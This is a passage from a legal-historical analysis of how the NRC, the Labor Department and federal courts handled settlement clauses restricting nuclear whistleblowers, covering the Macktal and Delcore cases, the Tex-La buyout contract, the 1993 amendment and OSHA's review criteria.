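The NRC had also asked whether every employment agreement should state that the worker remained free to give the agency safety information. Four commenters said yes and four said no. Hiatt thought the statement would leave workers in no doubt about this freedom, and Garde thought it would rule out any unwritten understanding that they should keep quiet.

The NRC decided against it because Polizzi's agreement had contained a similar statement, which had not made the restriction acceptable, and because Form 3 already informed workers of their rights. *Polizzi* shows only that a statement of rights cannot cure a bad clause. Such a statement could still have helped a worker whose agreement was vague, because the worker would read it in the contract that seemed to forbid the report. Form 3 is a poster displayed at plants, so it is not much use to someone who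 no longer works at one. The agency did say it would consider adding a line about settlements to the form.

The NRC also declined to make companies file their settlements publicly. Marvin Lewis, a Philadelphia resident, had suggested this in a letter to the NRC in May 1989, before the proposal came out. He thought companies were too biased to judge whether their own agreements hid a safety issue. The NRC was not convinced that filing would help significantly. Public filing would have exposed private terms, such as the settlement amount, that workers as well as companies might want to keep secret. But without it, the NRC would usually learn of a clause in the settlement of a private lawsuit only if someone showed it the agreement, and the worker best placed to do so might believe the agreement forbade it.

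Lewis and Garde both wanted the ban to protect what workers told other people, not just the NRC, and Lewis mentioned intervenors in particular. The NRC refused, saying it wanted to intrude as little as possible on the employer-employee relationship. This left a significant gap in the protection for hearings. The rule forbids an agreement that stops a worker from testifying, but an intervenor has to learn what the worker knows before it can call the worker as a witness. A term that forbade conversations with intervenors could therefore keep a witness away without mentioning testimony. A lawyer could argue that such a term would "otherwise discourage" testimony, but the NRC's refusal to protect speech to others would count against this.

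### Curtiss and agreements with people who are not employees

Commissioner Curtiss voted for the final rule "reluctantly". He thought its reasoning went further than its text, and he was worried about the precedent.

The Commission had decided that any restriction on telling the NRC about safety was unacceptable, even if the person could still reach the agency another way. Since the purpose was to keep information coming in, Curtiss argued, it should not matter whether the restriction came from an employment dispute. Employees might have better information because they had access to the plant, but he did not think this made it acceptable to restrict anyone else. He therefore found it "most improbable" that the Commission would accept a settlement that restricted a person who had never worked for the company. The rule did not cover such a settlement, but he thought it moved the Commission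 "in that direction".

His argument applies most obviously to citizens' groups. Garde's letter described a Kansas utility that had sued one such group, the Nuclear Awareness Network, and won a court order forbidding the group and its lawyers to disclose safety information that dozens of workers had given them. If the utility had instead imposed the same restriction through a settlement, the new rule would not have prohibited the agreement, because it would not have affected anyone's employment.

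The Commission could defend the narrower rule on legal grounds, since Section 210 protects employees and the new paragraphs extended an existing rule about employee protection. Employees are also easier to pressure because the company controls their pay and references. These are reasons to start with employees, but they do not answer Curtiss's point about information. An agreement that silences a local engineer can keep a board from hearing what it needs to know, even if the engineer never worked at the plant.

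The principle could be hard to limit. NUMARC had warned that people might misread the proposal as forbidding settlements of licensing cases, and Curtiss's reasoning makes that fear easier to understand. CASE's 1988 deal with TU Electric, for example, ended the Comanche Peak hearing but left the group free to send information to the NRC. In 1990 the Commission did not write a workable rule for people who are not employees. Such a rule would have to let a group drop its case but forbid it to promise to withhold what it knew from the NRC.

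## How the courts treated silence clauses, 1989 to 1999

The NRC's 1990 rule restricted what companies could put in future agreements. It left open what should happen to a settlement that a company had already paid for, and whether a worker could bring a case over a silence clause he had refused. The Labor Department and two federal appeals courts answered these questions in the cases of Joseph Macktal, the former Comanche Peak electrician, and John Delcore, the former foreman at Millstone.

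### Dole strikes out paragraph 3

On 14 November 1989, four months after *Polizzi*, Elizabeth Dole treated Macktal's settlement the same way. She held that paragraph 3, his promise to stay out of proceedings about Comanche Peak, was void as against public policy. She severed it, which left Macktal free to testify. She enforced the rest of the agreement, including his release of claims against Brown & Root, and dismissed his complaint.

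Macktal had wanted the Secretary to throw out the whole agreement. *Macktal v. Brown and Root, Inc* (1998), a later ruling by the Administrative Review Board, which had taken over issuing final decisions from the Secretary, lists the arguments she rejected. Macktal had argued that there was never a binding agreement, that his own lawyers and his lack of money had forced him into it, that the illegal term made the rest invalid, and that he could withdraw at any time before she approved it.

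Dole could sever paragraph 3 only if it was not essential to the bargain. Polizzi's clause met that test more easily. According to the Department of Labor's digest of whistleblower rulings, Gibbs & Hill had written to Dole waiving that clause, and she gave the waiver more weight than anything else. Paragraph 3 looks more important to the deal, since Billie Garde said Brown & Root's lawyer had specifically asked for it.

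### The 1991 appeal

The Fifth Circuit overturned Dole's order on 20 February 1991. She had compared herself to a judge enforcing a private contract, who can strike out a bad term. Judge Wisdom replied that she could not use this comparison to claim a power that Section 210 did not give her. Section 210 required all three parties to consent to a settlement, so one party could not rewrite it and impose the new version on the others. She could approve the agreement as written, reject it, or get both sides to accept a new version.

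Wisdom found the same principle in *Evans v. Jeff D.*, a 1986 Supreme Court case about the care of disabled children in Idaho. The state had offered the children more than they could hope to win at trial, on condition that they give up their claim to legal fees. An appeals court kept the settlement but removed the condition. The Supreme Court held that judges could approve or reject a settlement but could not enforce one the parties had not agreed to.

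He also made it easier than Dole had to treat a term as part of the deal. He asked whether one party could normally add or delete the term without the other's agreement, whereas she had asked whether paragraph 3 was essential. Under his test, nearly any term that lawyers had argued over would count as part of the deal.

The ruling did not release Macktal from his consent to the settlement. He had signed the release, taken his share of the money and admitted that he had agreed orally. The court accepted Dole's view that neither side could back out while she was reviewing the agreement. It also accepted that Macktal rather than Brown & Root should bear the risk of any misconduct by his lawyers, since he could have replaced them or sued them. Losing his income did not amount to duress.

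Almost seven years passed between the oral agreement and the Secretary's final decision. Holding both sides to an agreement during review makes more sense when the review takes a few weeks.

### Reich rejects the whole settlement

Robert Reich, the second labor secretary after Dole, gave that answer on 13 October 1993. Brown & Root wanted him to approve the agreement. It argued that paragraph 3 no longer mattered, because Macktal had told the government everything he knew and the NRC had ordered the industry not to enforce such terms. The company had also waived paragraph 3.

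Reich explained in *Macktal v. Brown & Root* why the company's claim that the clause was unenforceable, and its waiver of the clause, were not enough. The claim was only a prediction of what a future court would do. The waiver covered talking to the NRC about safety, but perhaps not talking to the Labor Department. Paragraph 3 also protected a long list of "Comanche Peak companies", and it was unclear whether Brown & Root had waived the clause on behalf of all of them.

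Reich cared more about other workers. If he approved a settlement containing a term the department had already condemned, whistleblowers elsewhere might conclude that employers could legitimately ask for it, because they would not know about the waivers and other details that made Macktal's case unusual. Reich thought it safer to refuse any agreement with questionable language, and after the Fifth Circuit's ruling he could no longer approve only the acceptable parts.

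Brown & Root also argued that Macktal had given up his claim by accepting $35,000, that he had ratified the settlement without paragraph 3 by keeping the payment after the government condemned the clause, and that his general release was a separate contract. Reich answered that the court had told him to judge the agreement as written, and that the release was plainly part of it. In his view, the company had paid voluntarily, because it paid before the Secretary approved the agreement and no settlement existed under Section 210 until then.

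In December 1991 Macktal had also asked the Secretary to rule in his favour without a trial, to punish what he called a conspiracy to conceal information from the NRC. Reich refused, noting that when the parties settled, neither the Labor Department nor the NRC had yet declared such terms improper.

### The $35,000 under each approach

Nobody recorded how much of the $35,000 was for the release and how much was for Macktal's silence. In a hypothetical split, Brown & Root would have paid $25,000 just to end the claim and added $10,000 for the silence required by paragraph 3.

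If the Secretary severs the clause, the company has wasted at most $10,000 and keeps the release, which was worth $25,000 to it. It may not even have wasted the $10,000, because the worker will probably stay silent until the clause is struck out. Dole, for example, severed paragraph 3 sixteen months after the licensing board had closed the Comanche Peak hearing. A company that expects the clause to be severed therefore has little reason not to ask for silence.

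Severing the clause also benefits the worker, who keeps the money and regains his right to testify. He can therefore show the clause to the Secretary without risking the payment.

Rejection costs the company much more. Brown & Root had paid $35,000 and then had to defend itself against the claim it thought it had settled. A company that expects this has a strong reason to leave the silence clause out.

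But the same threat of rejection can make a worker hide the clause. If the Secretary rejects the settlement, the worker gets his claim back, but the company may demand its money. Macktal had received only $15,000 of the $35,000, so a demand for the full amount would have left him $20,000 worse off than if he had never settled. A worker with a strong claim might take that risk, but one with a weak claim would do better to keep quiet and let the settlement stand, and he may be the only person outside the company who knows about the clause. A worker with no interest in testifying may also seek rejection because he regrets how much he settled for.

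In practice, Macktal did not have to repay the money before continuing his case. Brown & Root argued that his refusal to return it had extinguished his claim. Reich addressed that argument in a July 1995 order, the company did not appeal, and the case went to a hearing. In 2001 the company was still complaining that he had not repaid the money. The department's review board ruled similarly in a 1998 case, *Khandelwal v. Southern California Edison*. It held that an engineer who had accepted a severance package barring him from filing a Section 210 complaint had not made the bar valid by keeping the money.

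Rejection is probably the better rule when the Secretary is sure to see the agreement, because it deters companies from writing the clause. It works less well if the worker has to bring the clause to the Secretary's attention.

The department found ways to remove a clause without rejecting the whole settlement. In several cases in 1990, Dole asked both sides whether they objected to losing a clause, and removed it if they agreed or did not reply. This approach would not work if one side wanted the whole settlement thrown out, as Macktal did. In May 1994, Reich approved a settlement in *Brown v. Holmes & Narver* after removing a term that could have stopped the worker from volunteering information to government agencies. He could do this despite the Fifth Circuit's ruling because the agreement had a savings clause, which keeps the rest of a contract in force if one term fails.

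That exception respects what the parties agreed, but it also restores companies' old incentive to ask for silence. A company can add one standard sentence to the agreement and expect to lose only the silence clause if the Secretary objects. The review board confirmed the exception in 1999, although it had refused to sever a term in a 1997 case. The editor of the Department of Labor's digest thought that refusal was hard to reconcile with *Brown*.

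A company and a worker whose settlement was rejected might also settle again in secret, as may have happened in the case of a worker named Wampler. He withdrew his complaint against Pullman-Higgins in 1984 after a settlement that the Labor Department did not see. In 1990 he asked the department to reopen the case because the agreement contained an unenforceable clause. Labor Secretary Robert Reich rejected the settlement in 1994, and stood by his decision when the company offered to release Wampler from the clause. Just before the new hearing, Wampler withdrew his complaint again. The review board asked the department's lawyers to look into the withdrawal. The digest's editor inferred that the board suspected the two sides of hiding a second settlement from it.

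### The end of Macktal's case

Macktal got a hearing in February 1996, ten years after he filed his complaint. The judge recommended dismissing the complaint that November, and the Administrative Review Board dismissed it in January 1998.

Because the case came from Texas and predated the 1992 amendments, the board applied the narrow reading of Section 210 in *Brown & Root v. Donovan*, which no other appeals court shared. Macktal had told his managers on his last day that he was going to complain to the NRC, but he had not yet done so, and the board thought a plan to complain was not protected.

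Macktal appealed, and lost for a different reason. In the Fifth Circuit's *Macktal v. USDOL* (1999), Judge Eugene Davis first considered Macktal's visits to SAFETEAM, the in-house safety programme. Macktal argued that going to SAFETEAM was more than complaining to a boss. Its procedures required it to report some violations to the NRC, and treated a worker's visit as a warning that the worker might go to the agency with an allegation. But in 1993 the court had ruled against a worker at another Texas plant who had gone to that plant's SAFETEAM, and Davis's panel could not overturn an earlier panel's decision.

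Davis disagreed with the board about the last day. Section 210 protected a worker who was "about to commence" a proceeding. Those words would mean nothing if the worker had to contact the government first, so the section protected a written statement that he intended to complain to the NRC.

Macktal still had to show that Brown & Root had probably let him go because of that statement. In the same memorandum, he had asked to be relieved of his duties until the agencies had resolved matters. The board had found that a reasonable manager could only read this request as a resignation, and Davis saw enough evidence to support the finding.

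The word "until" somewhat supports Macktal's account, since people who resign do not usually say when they will come back. He testified that he had expected a transfer to other work. But he conceded that he should have written "current duties", and he did not mention a transfer when the company processed his departure. There was also testimony that Brown & Root had told him it had no reason to fire him and wanted him to stay.

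The ruling partly vindicated Garde, whose theory that Macktal was about to go to the NRC had failed in 1986. The Fifth Circuit accepted the theory thirteen years later, but Macktal's claim still failed. Brown & Root might therefore have won in 1986 as well. Without paragraph 3, the Secretary would probably have approved the settlement, and the company would have avoided years of litigation over a claim that proved worthless.

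### The settlement John Delcore refused

W. J. Barney, a contractor at Millstone, dismissed Delcore in September 1987. Delcore then took allegations to the NRC's inspector at the plant. A year later he sued Barney and the plant's operator, Connecticut Light & Power, for wrongful dismissal, defamation and breaking the state's whistleblower law. The Second Circuit's *Connecticut Light Power Company v. Secretary of United States Department of Labor* (1996) reproduces the main terms of the settlement that the operator's lawyer sent him on 8 February 1989.

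One paragraph matches paragraph 3 of Macktal's agreement almost word for word. The lawyers could have copied it from that agreement, which had been on file with the NRC since September 1988. Or they may have used a form already in circulation, which would fit the company's later description of such terms as commonplace.

Delcore's version was broader in one way, because it covered any proceeding in which the two companies had an interest, whoever the opposing lawyers were. It made an exception for events after the signing.

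Another paragraph allowed him to speak to NRC staff in person about dangers he had learned of at Millstone, but only if he believed in good faith that public safety was at risk and his purpose was to give the agency information it needed. He also had to avoid reporting in any way likely to bring the matter to anyone else's attention, which would have made a public filing nearly impossible. A worker who signed this would have taken a legal risk by reporting a problem when he was unsure how serious it was.

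Delcore's lawyer asked for changes on 28 March, and the company ended the talks on 25 April. On 11 May Delcore filed a Section 210 complaint about the draft itself. The Labor Department's district director declined to act, and in April 1990 an administrative law judge ruled for the companies. Reich reversed that decision in April 1995, almost six years after the complaint. He ordered the companies to stop discriminating, post the decision and pay Delcore's costs.

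Connecticut Light & Power appealed. On 31 May 1996 two of the three judges upheld the finding that offering the draft had broken the law. Judge John Walker dissented.

### Former employees

Section 210 protected an "employee", but Delcore had lost his job more than a year before the offer. Reich had read "employee" to include former employees if the alleged discrimination arose out of the job. The statute was meant to remedy retaliation, and the Senate committee had used "employee" and "any worker" interchangeably. Courts had read similar laws on discrimination by race, sex and age to cover former employees too.

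Walker thought the word "employee" plainly excluded anyone whose job had ended. He relied on *Robinson v. Shell Oil*, in which the full Fourth Circuit had excluded former employees from the retaliation section of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The Supreme Court had already agreed to review that decision, and in February 1997 it unanimously reversed it, leaving Walker without his best authority. The majority's reading also suits the problem better, since most workers who are offered a settlement have already left their jobs.

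### Whether an offer can harm the worker

The company's better argument was that it had done nothing to Delcore, who was free to refuse the draft settlement and did. Heaney, writing for the majority, answered that a company that uses a settlement to make a worker give up his statutory rights has the same aim as one that fires him, "keeping an employee quiet". He relied on *Secretary of Labor v. Mullins*, in which another appeals court had found that a mining company broke a similar law by offering to rehire a miner on illegal terms, even though the miner could also have refused.

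Walker replied that Delcore had no right to a settlement, so the offer and its withdrawal left him in the same position as before. He argued that *Mullins* was different because the mining company was offering a job. Section 210 forbade discrimination in the "compensation, terms, conditions, or privileges of employment", and Walker said Delcore had no terms of employment left to resolve because he had left Millstone in 1987. The majority thought the settlement was an attempt to resolve the final terms of his employment.

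Walker makes the stronger argument about Delcore's own loss. Delcore lost at most the chance of a settlement on lawful terms, which the company did not owe him. But Walker's reading would have left Section 210 with little effect on these clauses. If only a signed clause breaks the law, workers who refuse to sign have no case, though they are free to complain. The workers who do have a case are the least likely to bring it, because they have the company's money and a reason to stay silent.

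Walker also objected that the majority was in effect applying the NRC's ban to earlier conduct. The majority opinion dates the ban to October 1993 in a footnote, but that was when the NRC revised the ban, which it had adopted in March 1990. The mistake did not affect the result, because Connecticut Light & Power made its offer before either date. Walker's complaint has some force given Reich's reasoning in Macktal's case, where he refused to punish Brown & Root partly because nobody had declared such terms improper when it settled. Connecticut Light & Power made its offer five months before *Polizzi*, yet Reich found that it had broken the law.

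### The thirty-day limit

Delcore complained 92 days after receiving the draft, well past the deadline, but only 16 days after the company ended the talks.

The company argued that the time limit for complaining began when the whistleblower received the draft, or at the latest when his lawyer objected to it on 28 March, because a counter-offer ends an offer. The majority answered that his lawyer had only asked for changes, as the company's own lawyer had suggested. More importantly, it treated the whole negotiation as a continuing violation. Under that doctrine, a worker who complains in time about one act under a discriminatory policy can also complain about earlier acts under the same policy. The company had admitted to a general practice, and its last act under that practice was to withdraw the offer on 25 April.

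The reasoning on timeliness is the weakest part of the opinion. The court set aside Reich's finding that breaking off the talks was a separate violation, because the parties had not litigated it, but then relied on the same act to make the complaint timely. The Supreme Court later narrowed the continuing-violation doctrine in *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002), which held that each separate act of discrimination has its own filing deadline. A worker in Delcore's position would rarely need the doctrine now, because Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1992.

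### The NRC's reply to Delcore

Delcore had asked the NRC to act on the draft, which it declined to do. He had also argued that the wording was evidence of blacklisting. Wenzinger, the regional official who answered him, found no evidence in the wording or the rest of Delcore's letter that anyone had tried to blacklist him.

The NRC considered the problem with the unsigned draft already solved, but the Labor Department found that the draft broke federal law. The department issued its order six years after the offer, and it cost the companies little beyond Delcore's expenses, so the ruling mattered mainly as a precedent.

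### Why Macktal could not recover his legal costs

Macktal was the first to try to use that precedent. He asked the review board to make Brown & Root pay for his challenge to paragraph 3. In January 1998 the board agreed, citing Delcore's case, but limited the award to the time his lawyers had spent on the clause's legality.

Three years later, in *Macktal v. Brown and Root, Inc* (2001), the Administrative Review Board reversed its position. It pointed out that Section 210 allowed legal costs only after a complaint had led to a finding of discrimination and an order against the employer. Delcore had complained about the draft he received, whereas Macktal had complained about losing his job and had attacked the clause only as a reason not to approve his settlement. Nobody had held a hearing on whether Brown & Root discriminated against him by proposing the clause.

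The board reopened its decision because a clerical mix-up had kept it from seeing Brown & Root's brief. Macktal argued that the board had no authority to do this. The Fifth Circuit rejected his argument in *Macktal v. Chao* (2002), an appeal it described as the last stage of a long dispute.

The distinction follows the wording of the statute, but it favours a worker who refuses a clause over one who accepts it under pressure and challenges it later. Macktal had thirty days to complain about paragraph 3, and the lawyers advising him during that time were his own, who had negotiated it.

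### After the end of Chevron deference

The majority in Delcore's case asked only whether Reich's reading of Section 210 was "permissible", not whether it was the best one. It followed *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), in which the Supreme Court had told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now work out the best reading themselves, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

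*Loper Bright* did not cancel the Second Circuit's 1996 ruling. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* remained good law, and that their reliance on *Chevron* was not enough reason by itself to overrule them. He was discussing the Supreme Court's own precedents. But a panel of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, must ordinarily follow an earlier panel, so a company there would still have to persuade the full court or the Supreme Court to reject the ruling. The NRC's ban is also a separate regulation, which forbids the clause in an agreement whether or not a worker can bring a Section 210 case over being offered one.

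The change matters more in the rest of the country. Before 2024, the Labor Department could ask any other appeals court to accept its reading as reasonable. Now it would have to persuade the judges that an offer the worker refused really is discrimination in the terms of employment.

The department would probably win on whether Section 210 covers former employees, because the Supreme Court reached the same result under Title VII without deferring to an agency. It could have more trouble showing that a settlement offer is an adverse action. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), the Supreme Court held that Title VII's ban on retaliation extends beyond the workplace, partly because the ban lacks the phrase "terms, conditions, or privileges of employment". Section 210 contains that phrase, and Walker based his argument on it. The department's own record would not help much, since its district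 director and its administrative law judge had both rejected Delcore's complaint before Reich ruled for him.

The end of *Chevron* affects only part of the 1991 ruling in Macktal's case. Judge Wisdom held that the statute could not reasonably be read to let the Secretary sever a material term of a settlement, so that holding never depended on deference. But he deferred to Secretary Dole on whether a worker could withdraw his consent while she was still reviewing the agreement. The Administrative Review Board applied her answer again in 1999 to a worker named Beliveau, who wanted to leave a settlement that the Secretary had not approved. A court outside the Fifth Circuit could now reconsider that question without giving the department's view any special weight.

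## How the ban has been applied since 1990

The 1990 rule covers agreements that affect someone's employment. In 1992 Joseph Macktal's lawyers asked the NRC to act against a contract between two power companies, TU Electric and the Tex-La Electric Cooperative of Texas.

Tex-La, the Brazos Electric Power Cooperative and the Texas Municipal Power Agency had each owned a small share of Comanche Peak, and all three fought TU Electric over the plant in the Texas courts. Tex-La had withheld its payments since May 1986, alleging that TU Electric had not built the plant properly. TU Electric ended the lawsuits by buying its partners out. *Supplement to Petition to Intervene and Request for Hearing* (Orr, Orr and colleagues, 1992) gives the prices as about $456.9 million for the municipal agency's share in February 1988, $297.7 million for Brazos's that July and $163 million for Tex-La's in March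 1989. The Brazos contract is dated 5 July 1988, eight days before the licensing board closed the Comanche Peak hearing.

The partners knew things that a citizens' group could not easily find out. In August 1987, in written answers to the intervenors in the first reactor's construction permit case, Brazos accused TU Electric of "misrepresentations, non-disclosures, and threats". It listed 17 subjects on which it thought the utility had misled people, including the competence of contractors and the state of the quality programme. Brazos was suing TU Electric and had every reason to make it look bad, but it was also an owner of the plant, and its lawyers were still collecting documents and testimony for the Texas lawsuit. After the buyout, Brazos had no reason to give any of this to the licensing board.

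### The Tex-La contract

Tex-La's lawyer, William Burchette, wrote in May 1992 to R. Micky Dow, who opposed the plant through a group called the Disposable Workers of Comanche Peak. He said that Tex-La and its employees, attorneys and consultants were "precluded from assisting or cooperating in any way" with anyone opposing TU Electric over the plant's licensing. Three weeks later the National Whistleblower Center, chaired by Stephen Kohn, one of Macktal's lawyers, complained to the NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin. The Center asked the agency to suspend the first reactor's licence and the second reactor's construction permit.

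The Center had not yet seen the contract, but by October it had found a copy in the NRC's public document room. National Whistleblower Center (1992) quoted the terms the Center objected to. Tex-La had promised not to oppose TU Electric over Comanche Peak in any court or agency, directly or indirectly. The promise also covered anyone claiming through Tex-La, including employees, consultants and lawyers. The contract also stated that Tex-La's consultants and lawyers might have gathered information about the plant during the lawsuit. Tex-La promised to take whatever action was "necessary or appropriate" to prevent them from helping anyone against TU Electric in an NRC proceeding.

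TU Electric had already answered the complaint. Its *Response to Kohn 2.206 Petition Regarding Tex-La* (1992) pointed out that the contract was not secret, because the company had sent it to the NRC on 4 May 1989 with a request to change the plant's ownership. Senator Breaux held his hearing on silence clauses the same day. In January 1990, Tex-La and TU Electric signed an *Amended Agreement* (1990) that left the disputed promises almost unchanged.

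TU Electric argued mainly that 10 CFR 50.7(f) did not apply because the rule covers only employment agreements, and this was a sale of property that also settled a business dispute. The company added that the contract bound employees only when they acted for Tex-La, so an employee with a private worry about the plant could still go to the NRC or testify. One section also limited Tex-La's promise to what it could do without violating Section 210.

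TU Electric also had a good reply to the complaint about helping outsiders. It cited the NRC's 1990 refusal to extend the ban to agreements that stopped workers from talking to third parties. It also compared the contract to its 1988 deal with CASE, in which CASE had likewise promised not to contest the licence. Breaux had praised that deal at his hearing while criticising agreements that restricted what individuals could tell the NRC.

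### Who was right about Tex-La

TU Electric had the stronger argument about the rule's wording. The National Whistleblower Center never really explained how a contract between two utilities could be an employment agreement. It might have argued that Tex-La could keep its promise only by telling its staff not to help the intervenors, and that such an instruction would become a condition of their jobs. That reading is plausible, but it would stretch a rule that the Commission had deliberately limited to employment.

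The utility's claim that employees remained free to speak for themselves is less convincing. Burchette, the lawyer for the company that had signed the promise, made no such exception in his letter. A Tex-La engineer who asked the cooperative for advice in 1992 might well have received the same answer as Dow. The limit based on Section 210 would help only an engineer who knew about it and understood what the section protected.

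The Center also had a stronger argument than TU Electric about contact with intervenors. Section 210 protected workers who assisted in a proceeding, and in *Nunn v. Duke Power Company* (1987) the Labor Department had ruled that it protected a worker's contacts with the Palmetto Alliance, a citizens' group that had intervened in a licensing case. If talking to an intervenor is protected activity, an employment agreement that forbids it should violate the 1990 rule, despite what the NRC wrote about third parties when it adopted the rule. The NRC's two positions are difficult to reconcile, and a company drafting an agreement would be unwise to rely on the more permissive one.

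The contract probably had its greatest effect on the consultants, who had studied the plant most closely. Section 210 protected an employee who went to the NRC, whatever Tex-La had promised, but an outside engineer whom Tex-La had hired to study the plant for its lawsuit might not count as an employee. He would owe Tex-La confidentiality, and Tex-La had promised TU Electric to hold him to it. TU Electric noted that, under another section of the contract, Tex-La could only "encourage and solicit" its consultants to cooperate. The Center replied that lawyers, at least, could not ethically use a client's information without the client's consent, which Tex-La could no longer give.

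Commissioner Curtiss anticipated this problem in 1990, when he argued that a restriction on safety information should not become acceptable just because it arose outside employment.

### What the NRC did about the contract

On 12 August 1992, six days after TU Electric's reply, the NRC staff wrote that the agreements did not appear to violate Section 210 or 10 CFR 50.7. The staff then asked for more documents, and TU Electric's *Response to Request for Documents to Support NRC Staff Review* (1992) supplied the Brazos and municipal agency contracts in September.

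On 12 January 1993 Thomas Murley, the NRC's director of reactor regulation, wrote to TU Electric and the former co-owners. Brazos's reply of 10 February indicates that he wanted sworn answers from the co-owners about what they had done to make sure people could speak to the agency. The Commission took Murley's letter to mean that the staff agreed with the critics. NRC's *Order* (1993), dated 26 March, cited the allegation that TU Electric had made "restrictive settlement agreements with its co-owners" and noted that the staff had "reached a similar conclusion". The Commission gave the staff four days to report whether the co-owners' employees and contractors had known they could bring safety concerns to the NRC.

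On the last of those days, James Taylor, the agency's senior staff official, told the Commission that nobody had identified a violation. Black (1993), in *Comanche Peak Unit 2 Full-Power Licensing*, forwarded his memorandum to the utility. The two statements can both be true, because an agreement may restrict people without violating a rule that covers only employment agreements. The staff seems to have accepted that the contracts were restrictive, decided it could not punish anyone for them, and asked the companies to tell people they were free to talk. It had handled the agreements it found in 1989 in much the same way.

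Taylor also had to explain why the second reactor could get its full-power licence before the staff finished dealing with the complaint, which they expected to do in April. He conceded that the contracts might have caused someone to withhold safety information, but the petitioners had not named any issue on which they thought this had happened. Inspectors had spent about 12,000 hours at the second reactor since construction resumed, and a recent review had found that the in-house programme, SAFETEAM, gave employees a way to raise concerns.

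The inspections are evidence that the reactor was sound, but Taylor's other reasons are weaker. The petitioners could hardly be expected to know what was in information they had been refused, and they had at least pointed to Brazos's list of 17 subjects. SAFETEAM was for TU Electric's own workforce, so a consultant in another city, hired by a company that had since sold its share, would not have thought to take a concern there.

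The petitioners had also raised the contracts in a separate challenge to the second reactor's construction permit. They argued that TU Electric had delayed the reactor through deliberate misconduct, and that buying its partners' silence showed it had not changed. The licensing board rejected their petition in December 1992, and two of the petitioners, B. Irene Orr and D. I. Orr, appealed. On 30 March 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dismissed the case without deciding whether they were right. TU Electric had substantially finished the reactor by then, so it no longer needed the extra construction time they were contesting. The NRC (1993) announced the full-power licence a week later.

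A company could therefore learn from Tex-La that the ban was easier to avoid in a commercial deal than in a settlement with a worker, but avoiding it would still have been risky. If a former partner enforced such a promise by disciplining an employee who went to the NRC, the employee could bring a retaliation complaint, and the plant's licensee might face questions about its part in the arrangement.

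### The 1993 amendment

In October 1993 the NRC revised the ban to match the whistleblower law that Congress had passed a year earlier. That law renumbered Section 210 as Section 211 and made clear that it protected workers who complained only to their employers. The NRC (1993) added wording to the ban so that an agreement may not discourage an employee from giving information "to the NRC or to his or her employer".

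An employer may have a reason to forbid reports to itself when a worker settles but stays in the job. For example, a manager tired of memos about a pump could offer the worker a transfer in exchange for a promise to drop the subject. Under the 1990 wording, the company could have argued that the promise was harmless because the worker could still go to the NRC, but the amendment rules out that argument.

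The ban also grew because it covers whatever the rest of the section defines as protected activity, and the NRC expanded that definition. It now includes testimony to Congress or in any federal or state proceeding about the nuclear statutes. Under this definition, an agreement could not lawfully have kept Macktal from speaking to Breaux's subcommittee. The definition also includes refusing to do illegal work, if the worker has told the employer what is illegal about it. A settlement therefore cannot require a returning worker to promise never to refuse an assignment again.

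The 1990 rule had covered agreements affecting the "compensation, terms, conditions and privileges" of employment. The NRC also changed the "and" to "or", matching the statute. Under the old wording, a lawyer might have argued that an agreement had to affect all four.

Only three organisations commented. The industry group NUMARC and a union of plant guards supported the changes. The law firm Winston & Strawn, writing for four utilities, objected to a sentence stating that the NRC expected licensees to tell their contractors about the law against retaliation. The firm thought the sentence was too vague to enforce fairly, since it did not specify how or when a licensee should tell them.

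The NRC agreed that enforcement might be difficult and deleted the sentence instead of making it clearer. Yet in the same document, the agency wrote that it was still finding contractors who retaliated against workers. Licensees remained liable for what their contractors did, so a careful utility had enough reason to warn them anyway, but the deleted sentence would have mattered more at a careless utility.

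### Who reads settlements now

In the 1980s, the NRC might learn that a worker had settled but never see the terms. Since 2004, workers who allege retaliation have been able to ask for mediation with their employer before the NRC opens an investigation. If the two sides settle, the NRC checks the agreement for terms that would break the ban, then closes the retaliation complaint without investigating.

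Because the NRC sees the contract, a clause that silences the worker is unlikely to survive. But mediation does not solve the problem Billie Garde raised in 1989, that a settlement ends the case before anyone establishes whether the company retaliated. Mediation is probably still worthwhile for a worker who needs the money or wants to return to the job, and a long investigation might not establish whether there was retaliation either.

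The Labor Department still reviews settlements of Section 211 complaints. Its Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took over the investigations in 1997 and must approve any settlement reached during an investigation. If the parties settle later, an administrative law judge or the Administrative Review Board must approve the settlement.

In August 2016 OSHA issued criteria for these reviews, which apply to all the whistleblower laws it enforces. It will not approve an agreement that restricts a worker from giving the government information, filing a complaint or testifying. Nor will it approve one that requires the worker to:

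- notify the employer before filing a complaint or speaking voluntarily to the government;
- state that he or she has never reported anything to the government, or knows of no violation by the employer;
- give up an award from a government programme that pays whistleblowers.

If a clause is merely broad, such as a general promise of confidentiality, OSHA may ask the parties to add a sentence preserving the worker's right to do these things. Because the parties themselves agree to the change, this avoids the problem that caused Secretary Dole to lose in Macktal's case.

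Suppose a maintenance planner at a nuclear plant files a Section 211 complaint and the company offers $80,000 to settle it. The company's draft contains five promises. The NRC's ban and OSHA's criteria would probably treat them as follows.

| The planner promises to | NRC ban | OSHA criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the $80,000 secret | Allowed, if the planner can still show the agreement to the NRC | Allowed, with a similar exception for the government |
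| Say nothing negative about the company | Doubtful without an exception for protected activity | OSHA would ask for the exception |
| Tell the company about any subpoena | Probably allowed, but a duty to resist the subpoena is not | Not expressly listed; the criteria concern notice of voluntary contact |
| Give up any government whistleblower award | Unclear | Not approved |
| Never testify voluntarily | Forbidden | Not approved |

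The promise not to criticise the company is the one most likely to discourage reports unintentionally, because a planner who no longer has a lawyer may not realise that the company could never enforce it against a report to an inspector. Adding one sentence to the agreement that says so would prevent this misunderstanding.

Requiring notice of a subpoena is harder to judge. A company has an ordinary interest in knowing that a former employee will testify about its business, and the planner must testify either way. But investigators may not want the company to know yet whom they are questioning. An exception for subpoenas from the NRC and the Labor Department would let the company learn of testimony in private lawsuits without warning it of an investigation.

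The NRC pays no awards to whistleblowers, so waiving awards would not directly discourage a report to the NRC. But the waiver could discourage the planner from reporting the same facts to an agency that does pay them. OSHA's approach is more sensible for a nuclear worker whose employer has shareholders.

### Holtec's severance agreements

Both reviews require a complaint, and most people who leave a nuclear plant have never filed one. They may still sign severance agreements, which offer extra pay in return for a release of claims, and neither agency routinely sees these agreements.

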